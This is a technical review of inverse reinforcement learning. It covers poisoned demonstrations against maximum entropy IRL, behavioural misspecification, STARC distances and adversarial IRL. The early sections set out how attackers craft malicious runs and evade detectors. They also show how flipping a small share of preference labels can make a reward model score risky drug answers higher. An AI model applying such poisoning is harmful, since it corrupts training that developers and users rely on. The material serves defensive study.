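| κ | Largest loss in CliffWorld | Largest loss in Four Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 12 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 24 | 3.2 |
| 30 | not tested | 9.5 |

These limits assume that the deployed policy matches the average features. Alipanah describes training a new policy to maximise the recovered reward, and that policy might not match them. But the returns fell almost in a straight line as p increased, as expected for a noisy policy. A policy that always took the best action would be more likely to change in jumps. If the deployed policies were noisy, averaging the true returns of the demonstrations would have predicted most of the results without running IRL.

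The same formula suggests that the attack may not have been well hidden. For 10% of the data to lower the return by 10, the malicious runs must earn about 100 less than the expert's. Each run has only ten steps, and the expert needs several of those to reach the goal. The malicious runs must spend about half their steps or more in the cliff, so someone who looked at a few of them would probably notice.

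### What the attacker needs to know

Alipanah lists the fully informed attacker as a limitation of the study. The web page for the conference paper calls the attack "black-box", which normally means that the attacker has little inside knowledge, but step 2 uses the true reward. The attacker may not need the true reward, because one who can see the genuine demonstrations could run IRL on them and minimise the return under the recovered reward instead. The expert in these experiments behaves just as maximum entropy IRL assumes, so with enough data the attacker could recover almost the true ranking of policies, as with the rangers' randomised patrols. The attacker would still need to know how the environment works.

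The optimisation also needs much more computation as the number of states grows, and Alipanah tested only small grids with discrete states and actions. This limits the exact method more than it limits attackers, who can do harm without finding the worst possible demonstrations. They could instead train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a negative reward for success and a penalty for straying from the expert's features. None of these studies tested how well this would work on a real robot.

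Alipanah attacked only maximum entropy IRL and warns against assuming that the results apply to other methods, but other methods probably share the basic weakness. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations, which amounts to matching their occupancy measure. If GAIL matched the mixed dataset's occupancy measure exactly, its policy would have the same true return as the noisy policy above.

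### Detecting malicious runs

The similarity bound is supposed to make malicious demonstrations statistically indistinguishable from genuine ones, but whether it does depends on how many the attacker supplies. With κ = 1, an attacker can move 0.71 visits per run from one cell to another. If the number of visits to a cell normally varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, the shift is hard to detect in one run. Over 100 runs, the standard error of the average is 0.1, so the shift is obvious.

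The attacker would need a κ of about 0.28 to keep the shift below two standard errors in both cells. In CliffWorld, 10% of the data could then lower the return by at most 0.7. A data collector can therefore prevent most of the harm by comparing the averages of different contributors, if the collector knows which runs came from the same person. An attacker with 100 false accounts could avoid the comparison by sending one run from each.

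Alipanah tried a detection method that doesn't need contributors' names. A neural network compresses each run into a list of 64 or 128 numbers, called an embedding, and learns to reconstruct the run's actions from these numbers and the states. Unlike total feature counts, the embedding can reflect the order of events. Alipanah then projected the embeddings onto two dimensions to see whether expert and malicious runs formed separate groups.

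In Four Rooms, the malicious runs separated clearly from the expert's, and those with a higher κ were further away. In CliffWorld, the two overlapped considerably, and the expert's own runs split into several groups. Detection therefore looked easiest in Four Rooms, where the attack did the least damage.

These plots are only a first step, because Alipanah gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The detection tests also included much less careful attackers than the main experiments, with κ as high as 300 in Four Rooms and 100 in CliffWorld. If each feature counts visits to one cell, two 50-step runs can differ by only about 70, and two ten-step runs by about 14, so the highest settings would not limit the attacker. An attacker who knew about the detector could also require the optimisation to produce normal-looking embeddings.

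### Methods for honest mistakes

Maximum entropy IRL already allows for honest mistakes. Random mistakes mostly make the expert look less decisive. If an expert choosing between two routes takes the safe one 80% of the time and 30% of the dataset consists of random choices, the safe route's share is still 71%. Random choices can pull this share towards 50% but not below it, so the safe route keeps the higher recovered reward.

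Attackers who always take the shortcut can reverse the order once they supply enough of the data:

| Expert's choice of the safe route | Malicious share that reverses the order |
|---|---|
| 55% | 9% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 99% | 49% |

*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) presents a method for repairing damaged demonstrations, but it assumes that random noise affects a small proportion of the recorded states and actions independently. The method compresses the states and actions with neural networks and applies the local outlier factor, a test that flags points in sparser regions than their neighbours. It then treats the least unusual half of the data as clean and trains other networks on that half to restore the rest.

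This could work well for a faulty sensor, which might record an action that doesn't fit the state. But the malicious runs are accurate recordings of a real policy, so their actions already fit their states and there is nothing to restore. They may not look like outliers either, because if an attacker submits 100 very similar runs, each has many close neighbours. Genuine but rare actions could look more suspicious. Chen and colleagues try to reduce this problem because an action such as grasping an object may be infrequent but essential.

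Other methods estimate how skilled each demonstrator is. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani combine maximum entropy IRL with a model of two kinds of imperfection, biased rewards and variable actions. This model might describe an attacker fairly well as a demonstrator with a badly biased reward. But the data alone don't show whose reward is biased, so trusting the majority requires some other justification. Consistency isn't a reliable sign of skill, since an attacker can be perfectly consistent.

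An observer could also ask demonstrators to state how close to optimal they are, find the feasible set of rewards for each one, and keep only the rewards in every set. If all the demonstrators are honest, each new one can narrow the result without excluding the true reward. But a single attacker who falsely claims to be an expert could exclude it, however many honest people took part.

*Divide and Repair* (2023) comes closer to the real problem because it considers a demonstrator who secretly modifies some demonstrations to make an imitation learner fail. It uses options, which are policies for parts of a task. Splitting the task this way could help if an attacker changes only a few steps of a demonstration, since the rest would still be useful. In Alipanah's attack, however, a separate policy generates the entire demonstration, so it may have no genuine part to save.

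Alipanah's thesis proposes, but doesn't test, three ways to make IRL more robust: optimising for the worst plausible set of demonstrations, giving less weight to outliers, and combining rewards learned from different subsets of the data. The success of the last one would depend on how the engineer divided the data. If every subset were a random sample, each would contain about the same share of malicious demonstrations, and the recovered rewards would tend to be wrong in the same way. Dividing the demonstrations by contributor would confine each attacker's influence to one subset.

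An engineer could take the median of the contributors' averages instead of their mean. Suppose nine honest drivers pass close to a cliff about once per run and an attacker does so three times per run. The mean is 1.2, but the median stays near 1. However, the medians of separate features, taken together, may not correspond to any possible policy, and a minority of honest drivers with good reasons to use the cliff road would lose their influence along with the attacker. The median also fails against someone who controls more than half of the accounts.

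### Corrupted preference labels

Reward models trained on preferences have a similar weakness. Recent research has generally found that they tolerate a fair amount of random label error, but that a small number of deliberately chosen errors can teach them a narrow preference.

An attacker can change how a reward model scores answers on one topic by altering a small share of the dataset. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 preference records, of which 1,000 concern a particular drug, and people preferred the more cautious answer in 900 of those. If an attacker reverses 500 of these 900 labels, the cautious answer is preferred in only 400 of the 1,000 records. A reward model that fits the data will then score risky answers about this drug higher, although the attacker changed only 0.5% of the dataset. If the same number of errors occurred at random, about five of them would concern the drug. Random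 errors alone would make the model score cautious and risky answers equally only if half of all labels were wrong.

Changing labels is also easier than designing malicious demonstrations. The attacker leaves the prompts and answers unchanged, so they don't have to produce a physically possible run or keep its average features near an expert's, and a reversed label looks like an ordinary difference of opinion.

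Standard checks could miss the attack. The drug appears in only 1% of the records, so the model's accuracy on a typical set of correctly labelled test records would fall by less than one percentage point. If a second group relabelled 1,000 records chosen at random, they would find about five of the attacker's changes. Even if honest people disagreed on only 10% of records, those five would be among roughly 100 ordinary disagreements. Relabelling the records about the drug would expose the attack, but the developer would first have to suspect that topic.

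## Wrong assumptions about how the demonstrator behaves

IRL can return the wrong reward even when the demonstrator is honest and nobody has tampered with the data. This can happen when the observer uses the wrong behavioural model, for example one that treats every mistake as deliberate. More data won't help, because the observer will misread all of it in the same way.

Skalse and Abate study how wrong the model of the demonstrator can be before the recovered reward is wrong too. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines when the recovered reward ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how far apart the two rewards can be.

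### Three behavioural models

Most IRL methods use one of three models:

1. Optimality. The demonstrator takes only actions with the highest possible expected return.
2. Boltzmann choice. The demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the expected return of taking a and then acting perfectly. A larger β means fewer mistakes.
3. Maximum causal entropy. The demonstrator maximises E[Σ γ^t (R + αH)], where R is the reward at step t and H is the entropy of the choice made there. A larger α means more randomness.

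The second and third models both describe noisy choice, but a Boltzmann demonstrator plans as if it will make no more mistakes, while a maximum-entropy demonstrator allows for future mistakes. Only the third model fits the traveller who prefers a direct train to a faster route with risky connections. Suppose both exits at the end of the direct train give a reward of 1, while on the faster route the right platform gives 1.2 and the wrong one gives −5. With γ = 0.9 and α = β = 1, a Boltzmann traveller chooses the faster route 54% of the time and a maximum-entropy traveller chooses it 39% of the time. An observer who applied the Boltzmann model to the maximum-entropy traveller would wrongly infer that the direct train is better even for someone who never misses a connection.

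### Which rewards give the same behaviour

Potential shaping affects neither kind of noisy behaviour. A second harmless change, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, a ticket that pays 10 half the time can be replaced by a certain payment of 5, because all three models assume that the demonstrator cares only about averages. In 2022, Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and others proved that these are the only changes to the reward that leave either kind of noisy behaviour the same.

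This remaining ambiguity doesn't affect any decision in the same environment. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. The proof relies on the expected return J being a linear function of the occupancy measure. Two returns can rank all policies identically only if J₁ = aJ₂ + b, with a > 0. Multiplying the reward accounts for a, and shaping accounts for b. With |S| states and |A| actions, the occupancy measures fill a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, and shaping covers exactly the |S| missing directions, so only multiplication, shaping and redistribution can preserve the ranking.

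Under the optimality model, far more reward functions fit the same behavior. For any choice of state values ψ(s), a reward fits if E[R + γψ(s′)] equals ψ(s) for the best actions and is lower for all others. So rangers who always visit the waterhole don't reveal whether they prefer the grove or the ridge.

### Measuring the error with STARC

The 2024 paper measures errors with the STARC distance, which takes three steps to compute:

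1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution, and take the one with the smallest L2 norm.
2. Divide that reward by its norm, unless the norm is zero.
3. Take half the L2 distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. (Patel and colleagues' version for language models ranged from 0 to 2.) Shaping and scale don't affect EPIC but redistribution does, so two rewards that rank every policy identically can have an EPIC distance close to 1.

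In the rangers' example, step 1 only subtracts the average, so the rewards (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2) become (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). Once each is divided by √2, they are a distance of 1 apart, so the STARC distance is 0.5. This corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the rewards still have a fair amount in common. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal (unrelated) rewards, but by their own formula orthogonal rewards have a distance of 0.71.

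A small STARC distance limits the harm from using the wrong reward. Suppose someone replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because the recovered reward rates π₂ at least as highly. The loss in true return is then at most

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d

where J is the true return, d is the STARC distance, and U is a constant that depends on the environment but not on the rewards.

To see why, let s₁ and s₂ be the true and recovered rewards after step 2, and let Δ be the occupancy measure of π₁ minus that of π₂. Under the recovered reward, π₂ does at least as well as π₁, so s₂·Δ ≤ 0. Therefore s₁·Δ ≤ (s₁ − s₂)·Δ, which is at most 2d times the length of Δ. That length is at most √2/(1 − γ), so the loss is small when d is small. Step 1 removes the parts of the reward that no policy can affect, so the loss can be expressed as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

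The bound applies to any pair of policies, including ones that a full optimiser would not choose. With the second and third sites swapped, the recovered reward gives a value of 2 both to always visiting the ridge and to splitting visits equally between the waterhole and the grove. Their true values are 1 and 2.5. A ranger who treated the two policies as equal could lose 1.5 out of a possible 2 by choosing the ridge, although a ranger who followed the best policy would go to the waterhole and lose nothing.

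Skalse and Abate also cite a lower bound. For any true reward and recovered reward, some change of policy does not reduce the recovered reward but reduces the true reward by at least a fixed multiple of the STARC distance between the two. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

### Which departures each model tolerates

Let f be the behavioural model that the observer assumes and g the rule that the demonstrator actually follows. Each maps a reward to a policy. The observer sees the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and infers a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if R̂ is always equivalent to R*. They also require that R̂ is equivalent to R* when the demonstrator does follow f, and that f can produce every policy that g can.

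Two rewards are equivalent under the weaker of two standards if they have the same optimal policies, and under the stronger if they rank all policies identically.

| Assumed model | Optimal policies are right if | The full ranking is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even if the model is exactly right |
| Boltzmann choice | The demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | The demonstrator is a Boltzmann agent with any β |
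| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | The demonstrator is a maximum-entropy agent with any α |

The proofs for the two noisy models depend on a lemma, which shows that f is robust to g only if g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R, where t maps each reward to one that is equivalent in the chosen sense. In other words, f is robust only if a demonstrator who departs from the model still behaves exactly as the model predicts for some equivalent reward. The proof starts with any policy that g produces and finds a reward for which f produces the same policy. If f is robust, that reward must be equivalent to the true one, so t can map the true reward to it.

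For the stronger standard, t can consist only of shaping, redistribution and scaling. The first two don't affect noisy behaviour, and scaling has the same effect as changing β or 1/α. The observer can therefore recover the right ranking without knowing the amount of noise, as with the rangers' randomised patrols.

Boltzmann choice tolerates more error under the weaker standard because the model always infers the highest value for the action the demonstrator takes most often. Suppose the waterhole, grove and ridge are worth 3, 2 and 1, but the rangers visit them 40%, 25% and 35% of the time. The model identifies the waterhole as the best site but reverses the order of the other two. If the rangers went to the ridge most often, perhaps because it was close to their base, the model would also get the best site wrong.

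The result for optimality follows from counting. With one state and three actions, there are seven sets of optimal actions: three with one action, three with two and one with all three. Rewards also fall into seven groups according to their optimal policies, and the model matches each set to one group. If the demonstrator departs from the model for even one reward, it shows a set matched to a different group, and the observer infers a reward from that group. An observer who took the model literally would treat one careless visit to the ridge as proof that the ridge is as good as the waterhole. The observer cannot recover the full ranking because there are infinitely many rankings and only seven behaviours.

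Maximum entropy does worse than Boltzmann choice by the weaker standard because its most common action isn't always the best one, as the train example shows. But the traveller's caution in that example is sensible, so Boltzmann choice doesn't necessarily describe people better.

### Errors in discounting

All three models also require a discount factor, which researchers often choose somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after two steps. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, the agent picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.62)), or about 65%.

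An observer who knows that the immediate reward is 1 can correctly infer from this percentage that the later reward is worth 1.62 now. But if the observer assumes γ = 0.5, they will infer that the later reward is 1.62/0.25 = 6.48, more than three times its true size.

| Assumed discount factor | Inferred later reward |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 2.00 |
| 0.89 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 2.53 |
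| 0.7 | 3.31 |
| 0.5 | 6.48 |

The wrong reward still reproduces the agent's behaviour if the observer also uses the wrong discount factor to predict it. The two errors cancel, so someone who only wants to imitate the agent in this task might never notice them.

In the table, a small error in γ causes a small error in the reward. The 2023 paper expected something similar in general. It proved that a wrong discount factor rules out any guarantee of exactly the same optimal policies, but suggested that with nearly correct factors the policies would "presumably" be similar. The 2024 paper shows that even this is not guaranteed. Call f D-robust to g if the STARC distance between the recovered and true rewards never exceeds D. For any model f_γ that ignores shaping with its own discount factor, the theorem is

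if γ₁ ≠ γ₂, then f_γ₁ is not D-robust to f_γ₂ for any D < 0.5.

This applies to all three models, because shaping the reward does not change the behaviour they predict. It holds however close γ₁ and γ₂ are, in any environment where at least one choice affects what happens next.

The proof works like a loan. Someone with a discount factor of γ = 0.89 is indifferent to receiving 1,000 one step from now and paying back 1,123.60 the step after, because 0.89 × 1,123.60 = 1,000. In the example, an observer who assumes γ = 0.89 and doesn't know the middle step's reward could add this loan to the later reward and fit the behaviour just as well. But at the true factor of 0.9, the loan costs about 10.1, so the recovered reward would make waiting look much worse than taking 1 now, although the agent usually waits.

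At a discount factor of 0.89, the loan and its reverse are both worth nothing, so they produce the same behaviour in an agent with that discount factor. At 0.9, they rank policies in opposite order, which gives a STARC distance of 1. An observer who sees the same behaviour in both cases must infer the same reward, and by the triangle inequality that inferred reward is at least 0.5 away from one of the two.

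The table avoids this problem because the observer knows every payment except one. The 2023 paper mentions a similar exception, in which only one transition has any reward. The discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so getting it wrong does no harm by the weaker standard. An observer can make such assumptions to rule out strange loans, but they help only if the true reward satisfies them.

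### Errors in the environment model

The observer also needs to know the transition probabilities, which are the chances that each of the demonstrator's actions leads to each state. The 2024 paper proves the same result for these, with S′-redistribution in place of shaping. If the assumed probabilities are wrong for even one action in one state, no model whose predictions are unchanged by S′-redistribution can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5.

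The proof here works like a bet that pays 1,000 if a coin lands heads and loses 1,000 if it lands tails. The bet is worth nothing on average if the coin is fair, but 20 if heads has a probability of 51%. An observer who assumes the coin is fair can add the bet, or its reverse, to the recovered reward and explain the behaviour equally well. But the real coin is biased, so a large enough bet outweighs the rest of the reward.

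Skalse and Abate give a less artificial example on an icy grid. When the agent tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and likewise for the other three directions. One reward gives 1 for any move towards the right and −1 for any move towards the left. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On ice, both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down, so the agent behaves the same way under either. Without ice, the agent always moves straight, so it would go right under the first reward and left under the second. An observer who didn't know about the ice might choose either reward.

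### Nearly identical policies from very different rewards

The demonstrator's rule may also differ slightly from the assumed one, or the observer may have estimated the policy from a limited sample. The 2024 paper proves that a behavioural model tolerates all such small changes if and only if very different rewards always produce very different policies. If two very different rewards produced almost the same policy, a small change could turn one policy into the other.

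Neither of the noisy models passes this test. The next theorem covers every continuous model, meaning one in which a small enough change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy. For any D below 1 and any δ above 0, some pair of rewards has a STARC distance greater than D and policies less than δ apart. The table shows two examples with Boltzmann choice at β = 1:

| Rewards for waterhole, grove and ridge | Share of visits | STARC distance |
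|---|---|---|
| 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 33.67%, 33.33%, 33.00% | |
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 33.00%, 33.33%, 33.67% | 1 |
| 30, 20, 10 | 99.995%, 0.005%, almost 0% | |
| 30, 10, 20 | 99.995%, almost 0%, 0.005% | 0.5 |

In the first pair, the rangers hardly care where they go, and an observer would need to see about 60,000 visits before the waterhole's expected lead over the ridge reached two standard errors. In the second pair, the rangers care so much that they almost never visit the other sites, so the observer has almost no data for ranking those sites.

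The proof uses pairs like the first. For any reward R that affects behaviour, a tiny multiple of R and the same multiple of −R have opposite rankings but produce almost the same policy. Skalse and Abate argue that the observer can't avoid this problem by assuming such weak preferences are rare and ruling out tiny rewards, because adding the same large amount of shaping to both rewards makes them arbitrarily large without changing either policy.

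This reply depends on measuring the reward's size before removing the shaping. If the observer limits the size of the reward left after step 1 of the STARC calculation, excluding both very small and very large values, the theorem no longer applies. Different STARC rankings then produce different policies, and a standard continuity argument, which the paper doesn't make, shows that a small enough change in policy can't cause an error larger than the observer tolerates. The theorem is therefore mainly a warning about demonstrators who act almost at random or who almost never take certain actions.

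### Are typical errors this large?

All these theorems describe the worst case. A single pair of rewards is enough to show a model isn't robust, even if IRL infers nearly every other reward almost correctly. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the analysis to a set of likely rewards, such as simple ones. If the true reward belongs to the set with probability 95%, and the IRL method always picks a reward from the set when one fits, any guarantee for the set holds with probability at least 95%. They don't work out how large the errors would be for a realistic set.

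In a 2021 study cited in Skalse and Abate's longer article, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan tested IRL with many models of irrational behaviour from psychology. They found that using the wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that more accurate models reduced them. The second finding is encouraging because the worst-case theorems don't guarantee that a more accurate model reduces the error at all. That finding resembles the table of discount factors more than the loan example.

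A theoretical paper by Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan shows that when actions are continuous, arbitrarily small errors in the model of the demonstrator can cause very large errors in the reward's parameters. But it measures the reward error by Euclidean distance, which Skalse and Abate consider a poor guide to how different two rewards are.

Real people also depart from the standard models in ways that changing β or γ can't fix. For example, behavioural research suggests that many people discount hyperbolically, so the value of a reward after t days might be its size divided by 1 + t. A person who discounts this way prefers a reward of 1 today to 1.8 tomorrow, which is worth only 0.9. But 1 in ten days is worth 0.09 and 1.8 in eleven days is worth 0.15, so the same person prefers to wait for the larger reward. No single exponential discount factor explains both preferences, since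 the first needs 1.8γ to be below 1 and the second needs it to be above 1. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would have to attribute the reversal to noise or to a reward that changes with the date. Whether hyperbolic discounting leads to theorems like those above was still an open question in the 2024 paper.

Researchers have built IRL methods for hyperbolic discounting, risk aversion and false beliefs, but a person can have all three at once. The resulting error is hard to measure because researchers must know the person's true reward to check the recovered one. One way to know it is to give people tasks whose rewards the researchers have set.

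### Learning the behavioural model from data

An observer who tries to learn the model instead of assuming it can't reliably learn both the model and the reward from the same behaviour, even with a preference for simple explanations. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed this in 2018, as Skalse and Abate explain. For example, a demonstrator who perfectly maximises a reward R behaves exactly like one whose reward is −R and who perfectly minimises it, so behaviour alone can't distinguish them.

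An observer can resolve this ambiguity by watching people in tasks where the goal is known, learning what kinds of mistakes they make, and allowing for those mistakes when the goal is unknown. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this by training a neural network to predict a demonstrator's policy from the reward, then searching for the reward that best explained a new policy. They concluded that the approach faced significant practical difficulties.

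Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, skip the behavioural model and learn to predict the reward directly from behaviour:

1. Collect many tasks with known rewards. For each one, record some behaviour and a separate set of states labelled with their rewards.
2. Train one network to summarise the recordings of a task as a list of numbers.
3. Train a second network, together with the first, to predict the reward of any state from that list. Training minimises the squared error.
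4. For a new task with an unknown reward, feed in the recordings and train a policy on the predicted reward.

With unlimited data, this method provably converges to the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probability given the observed behaviour. Since expected return is linear in the reward, a policy optimal for this average has the highest expected return given that behaviour. The method doesn't remove the ambiguity, so if the behaviour fits two goals equally well, the prediction is an even mixture of them. The proof also assumes that the networks can represent the right answer, that training finds it, and that the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data.

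Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with scripted demonstrators, some of them very misleading. In the "hard" demonstrations, the arm circled the wrong place. In one task the arm had to reach a goal, and in the other it had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. A score of 1 means it ended at the goal, and 0 means it ended no closer than it started.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
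|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Three standard imitation methods, including adversarial IRL, scored 0 or less on both tasks, so assuming near-optimal behaviour fails completely when demonstrators are this misleading. However, those methods used only the demonstrations for one task, while the new method also had up to 12.8 million labelled states from other tasks. The comparison shows how useful the extra data are, but not how much of the gain comes from the way the new method uses them.

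The method learned even from gestures, in which the arm only reached towards the goal and never picked anything up. Policies trained on the reward inferred from these gestures scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. Consistent mistakes caused less trouble than random ones. An observer who has learned that a demonstrator always aims at the mirror image of the goal can work out exactly where the goal is.

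The researchers also compared their method with Shah and colleagues' in grid environments designed by the latter. The demonstrators had six kinds of systematic behaviour, each with and without added noise, and the training data contained 5,000 pairs of policies and rewards. The new method did at least as well in every case and recovered nearly all the achievable reward. But in this comparison the method was given each demonstrator's entire policy, which an observer of real people would rarely have.

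Its failures mostly came from gaps in the labelled states. If a policy could reach states unlike any labelled state, the predicted reward there was sometimes too high, and the policy exploited the error. Some imitation methods avoid unfamiliar states by staying close to the demonstrations, but when the demonstrations are wrong, this would keep the policy close to the wrong behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest staying close to the labelled states instead, or collecting new labels for the states the policy visits.

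When the demonstrators are people, the hardest requirement to meet is probably that their rewards are known. A researcher could pay drivers in a simulator according to a published score and learn how their driving differs from the best possible driving. But to infer what the same drivers want on a real road, the researcher must assume that they make the same kinds of mistakes when nobody is scoring them. Stress, habit or real danger could change how they drive, and recordings from the road wouldn't show whether their mistakes or their goals had changed.

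## Using a recovered reward in a changed environment

A reward that explains how people drive in a simulator may still produce bad driving on a real road. This is a problem because one of the main reasons to infer a reward is to reuse it in new environments. With a reward, a learner should be able to find new actions instead of repeating ones that no longer work, as a copied policy would.

The best-known attempt to recover such a reward is adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) present in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. "Adversarial" refers to a contest between a policy and a classifier during training, not to an attacker. The classifier learns to distinguish the policy's steps from the demonstrator's, and the policy learns to make them indistinguishable. AIRL is meant to recover a reward that still works after the dynamics (the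 transition probabilities) change.

### When shaping stops being harmless

Potential shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but a recovered reward can contain shaping in a form that preserves the ranking only under the original dynamics. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with three states, which can be pictured as a hall and two rooms. A robot in the hall opens the left or the right door, enters a room, and returns to the hall on the next step. It receives a reward of 1 for returning from the good room and −1 for returning from the bad room. At first, the left door leads to the good room.

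With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 1 for the good room, −1 for the bad room and 0 for the hall, shaping moves the reward from the return trip to the choice of door:

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 0 | 0.9 |
| Open the right door | 0 | −0.9 |
| Return from the good room | 1 | 0 |
| Return from the bad room | −1 | 0 |

Both rewards make the left door the best choice. Suppose someone swaps the rooms. The shaped reward still gives 0.9 for opening the left door, so a robot trained on it goes left every time and loses 1 on every return. Trained on the true reward, it would learn to go right.

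The shaped reward fails here because it depends on the action instead of the room it leads to. If it gave 0.9 for entering the good room by either door, it would still work after the swap, since true potential shaping is harmless under any dynamics. Fu and colleagues state as a theorem that a reward that still works after every change of dynamics can depend only on the current state. The reward for entering a room is a counterexample, because it also depends on the next state. Their proof covers only a reward that depends on the action.

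### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL's classifier gives the probability that a step from s to s′ by action a came from the demonstrator:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here π is the current policy. The function g is the recovered reward, and h is a potential that should absorb the shaping. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy and record what it does.
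2. Adjust g and h so that the classifier better distinguishes these recordings from the demonstrations.
3. Improve the policy with the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s). The second part is a bonus for staying random.

If training succeeds, the policy matches the demonstrator and the classifier does no better than chance. D is then 1/2 everywhere, so f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of taking each action.

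Suppose a cat chooses at every step between a sunny spot and a shady one, and the sunny spot is worth 1 more per step. With γ = 0.9 and noisy choice at α = 1, the cat picks the sunny spot 71% of the time from either spot. The logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 0.9. Since g(s) and h(s) depend only on the current spot, this difference must come from γh(s′), so h is 1 higher for the sunny spot. Because the cat behaves the same way from both spots, g(s) − h(s) must be the same for both. So g is also 1 higher for the sunny spot, which is the true difference in reward.

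Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h the demonstrator's value function plus a constant, under these conditions:

- The true reward and g depend only on the current state.
- The environment is deterministic.
- The classifier reaches its optimum.
- All states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

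The constant is harmless on endless runs, but if a run can end early, adding a reward to every step encourages delay.

The hall and its two rooms don't meet the last condition, because no state leads to both the hall and a room. A potential of 2 for both rooms therefore gives another reward that depends only on the state, with 1.8 in the hall, −1 in the good room and −3 in the bad one. This reward fits the robot's behaviour perfectly. But if the robot can wait in the hall of the new building, it will stay there forever to collect 1.8 per step, although the true reward there is 0. If the robot had been free to wait during the demonstrations, all the states would have been linked and its behaviour would have ruled this reward out.

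If g can also depend on the action, it can represent all of f without h. The recovered reward then favours whatever the demonstrator did, as the shaped reward favoured the left door.

### An altered maze and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states, only one of which gave a reward. When the reward term g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal under new transition probabilities. When g could also depend on the action, the policy trained on the learned reward did only slightly better than random choice.

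They then tried two harder tasks. In the first, a point in a maze had to go left around a wall to reach a goal, and in the altered version it had to go right. The second used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. The researchers disabled and shrank its two front legs, so it needed a new gait.

They compared AIRL with GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial design that classifies whole runs instead of single steps. They also copied over a policy trained by GAIL, which doesn't recover a usable reward. The scores are averages over five runs in the altered environments:

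| Method | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, reward on states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, reward on states | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy, copied | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. The reward on states and actions did about as well as the copied policy, because both led the agent towards the old route, which was now blocked. In the ant task, only the state-only reward produced any forward movement. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the original had run sideways. Fu and colleagues describe the transferred behaviour as optimal or near-optimal, but the ant scored only 41% as much as one trained on the true reward.

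The state-only reward may have transferred well partly because it was simple. In these two tasks, g was a linear function, which can't easily memorise a route, while GAN-GCL used a two-layer neural network. Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, since AIRL's other reward also used a linear function and failed.

Restricting the reward to states can also worsen performance. In ordinary imitation in an unchanged environment, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah when its reward could depend on actions, and 891.9 when it could depend only on states. A state-only reward cannot include a penalty for effort, for example, because that penalty depends on the action.

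*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tries to remove the restriction. It learns a reward on states and actions, but ties the potential to empowerment, a measure of how much the agent's actions can influence what happens next. AIRL's recovery theorem doesn't cover this method because the theorem requires the potential to match the value function. If the classifier reaches the same optimum as AIRL's, any difference between value and empowerment will remain in the recovered reward as shaping.

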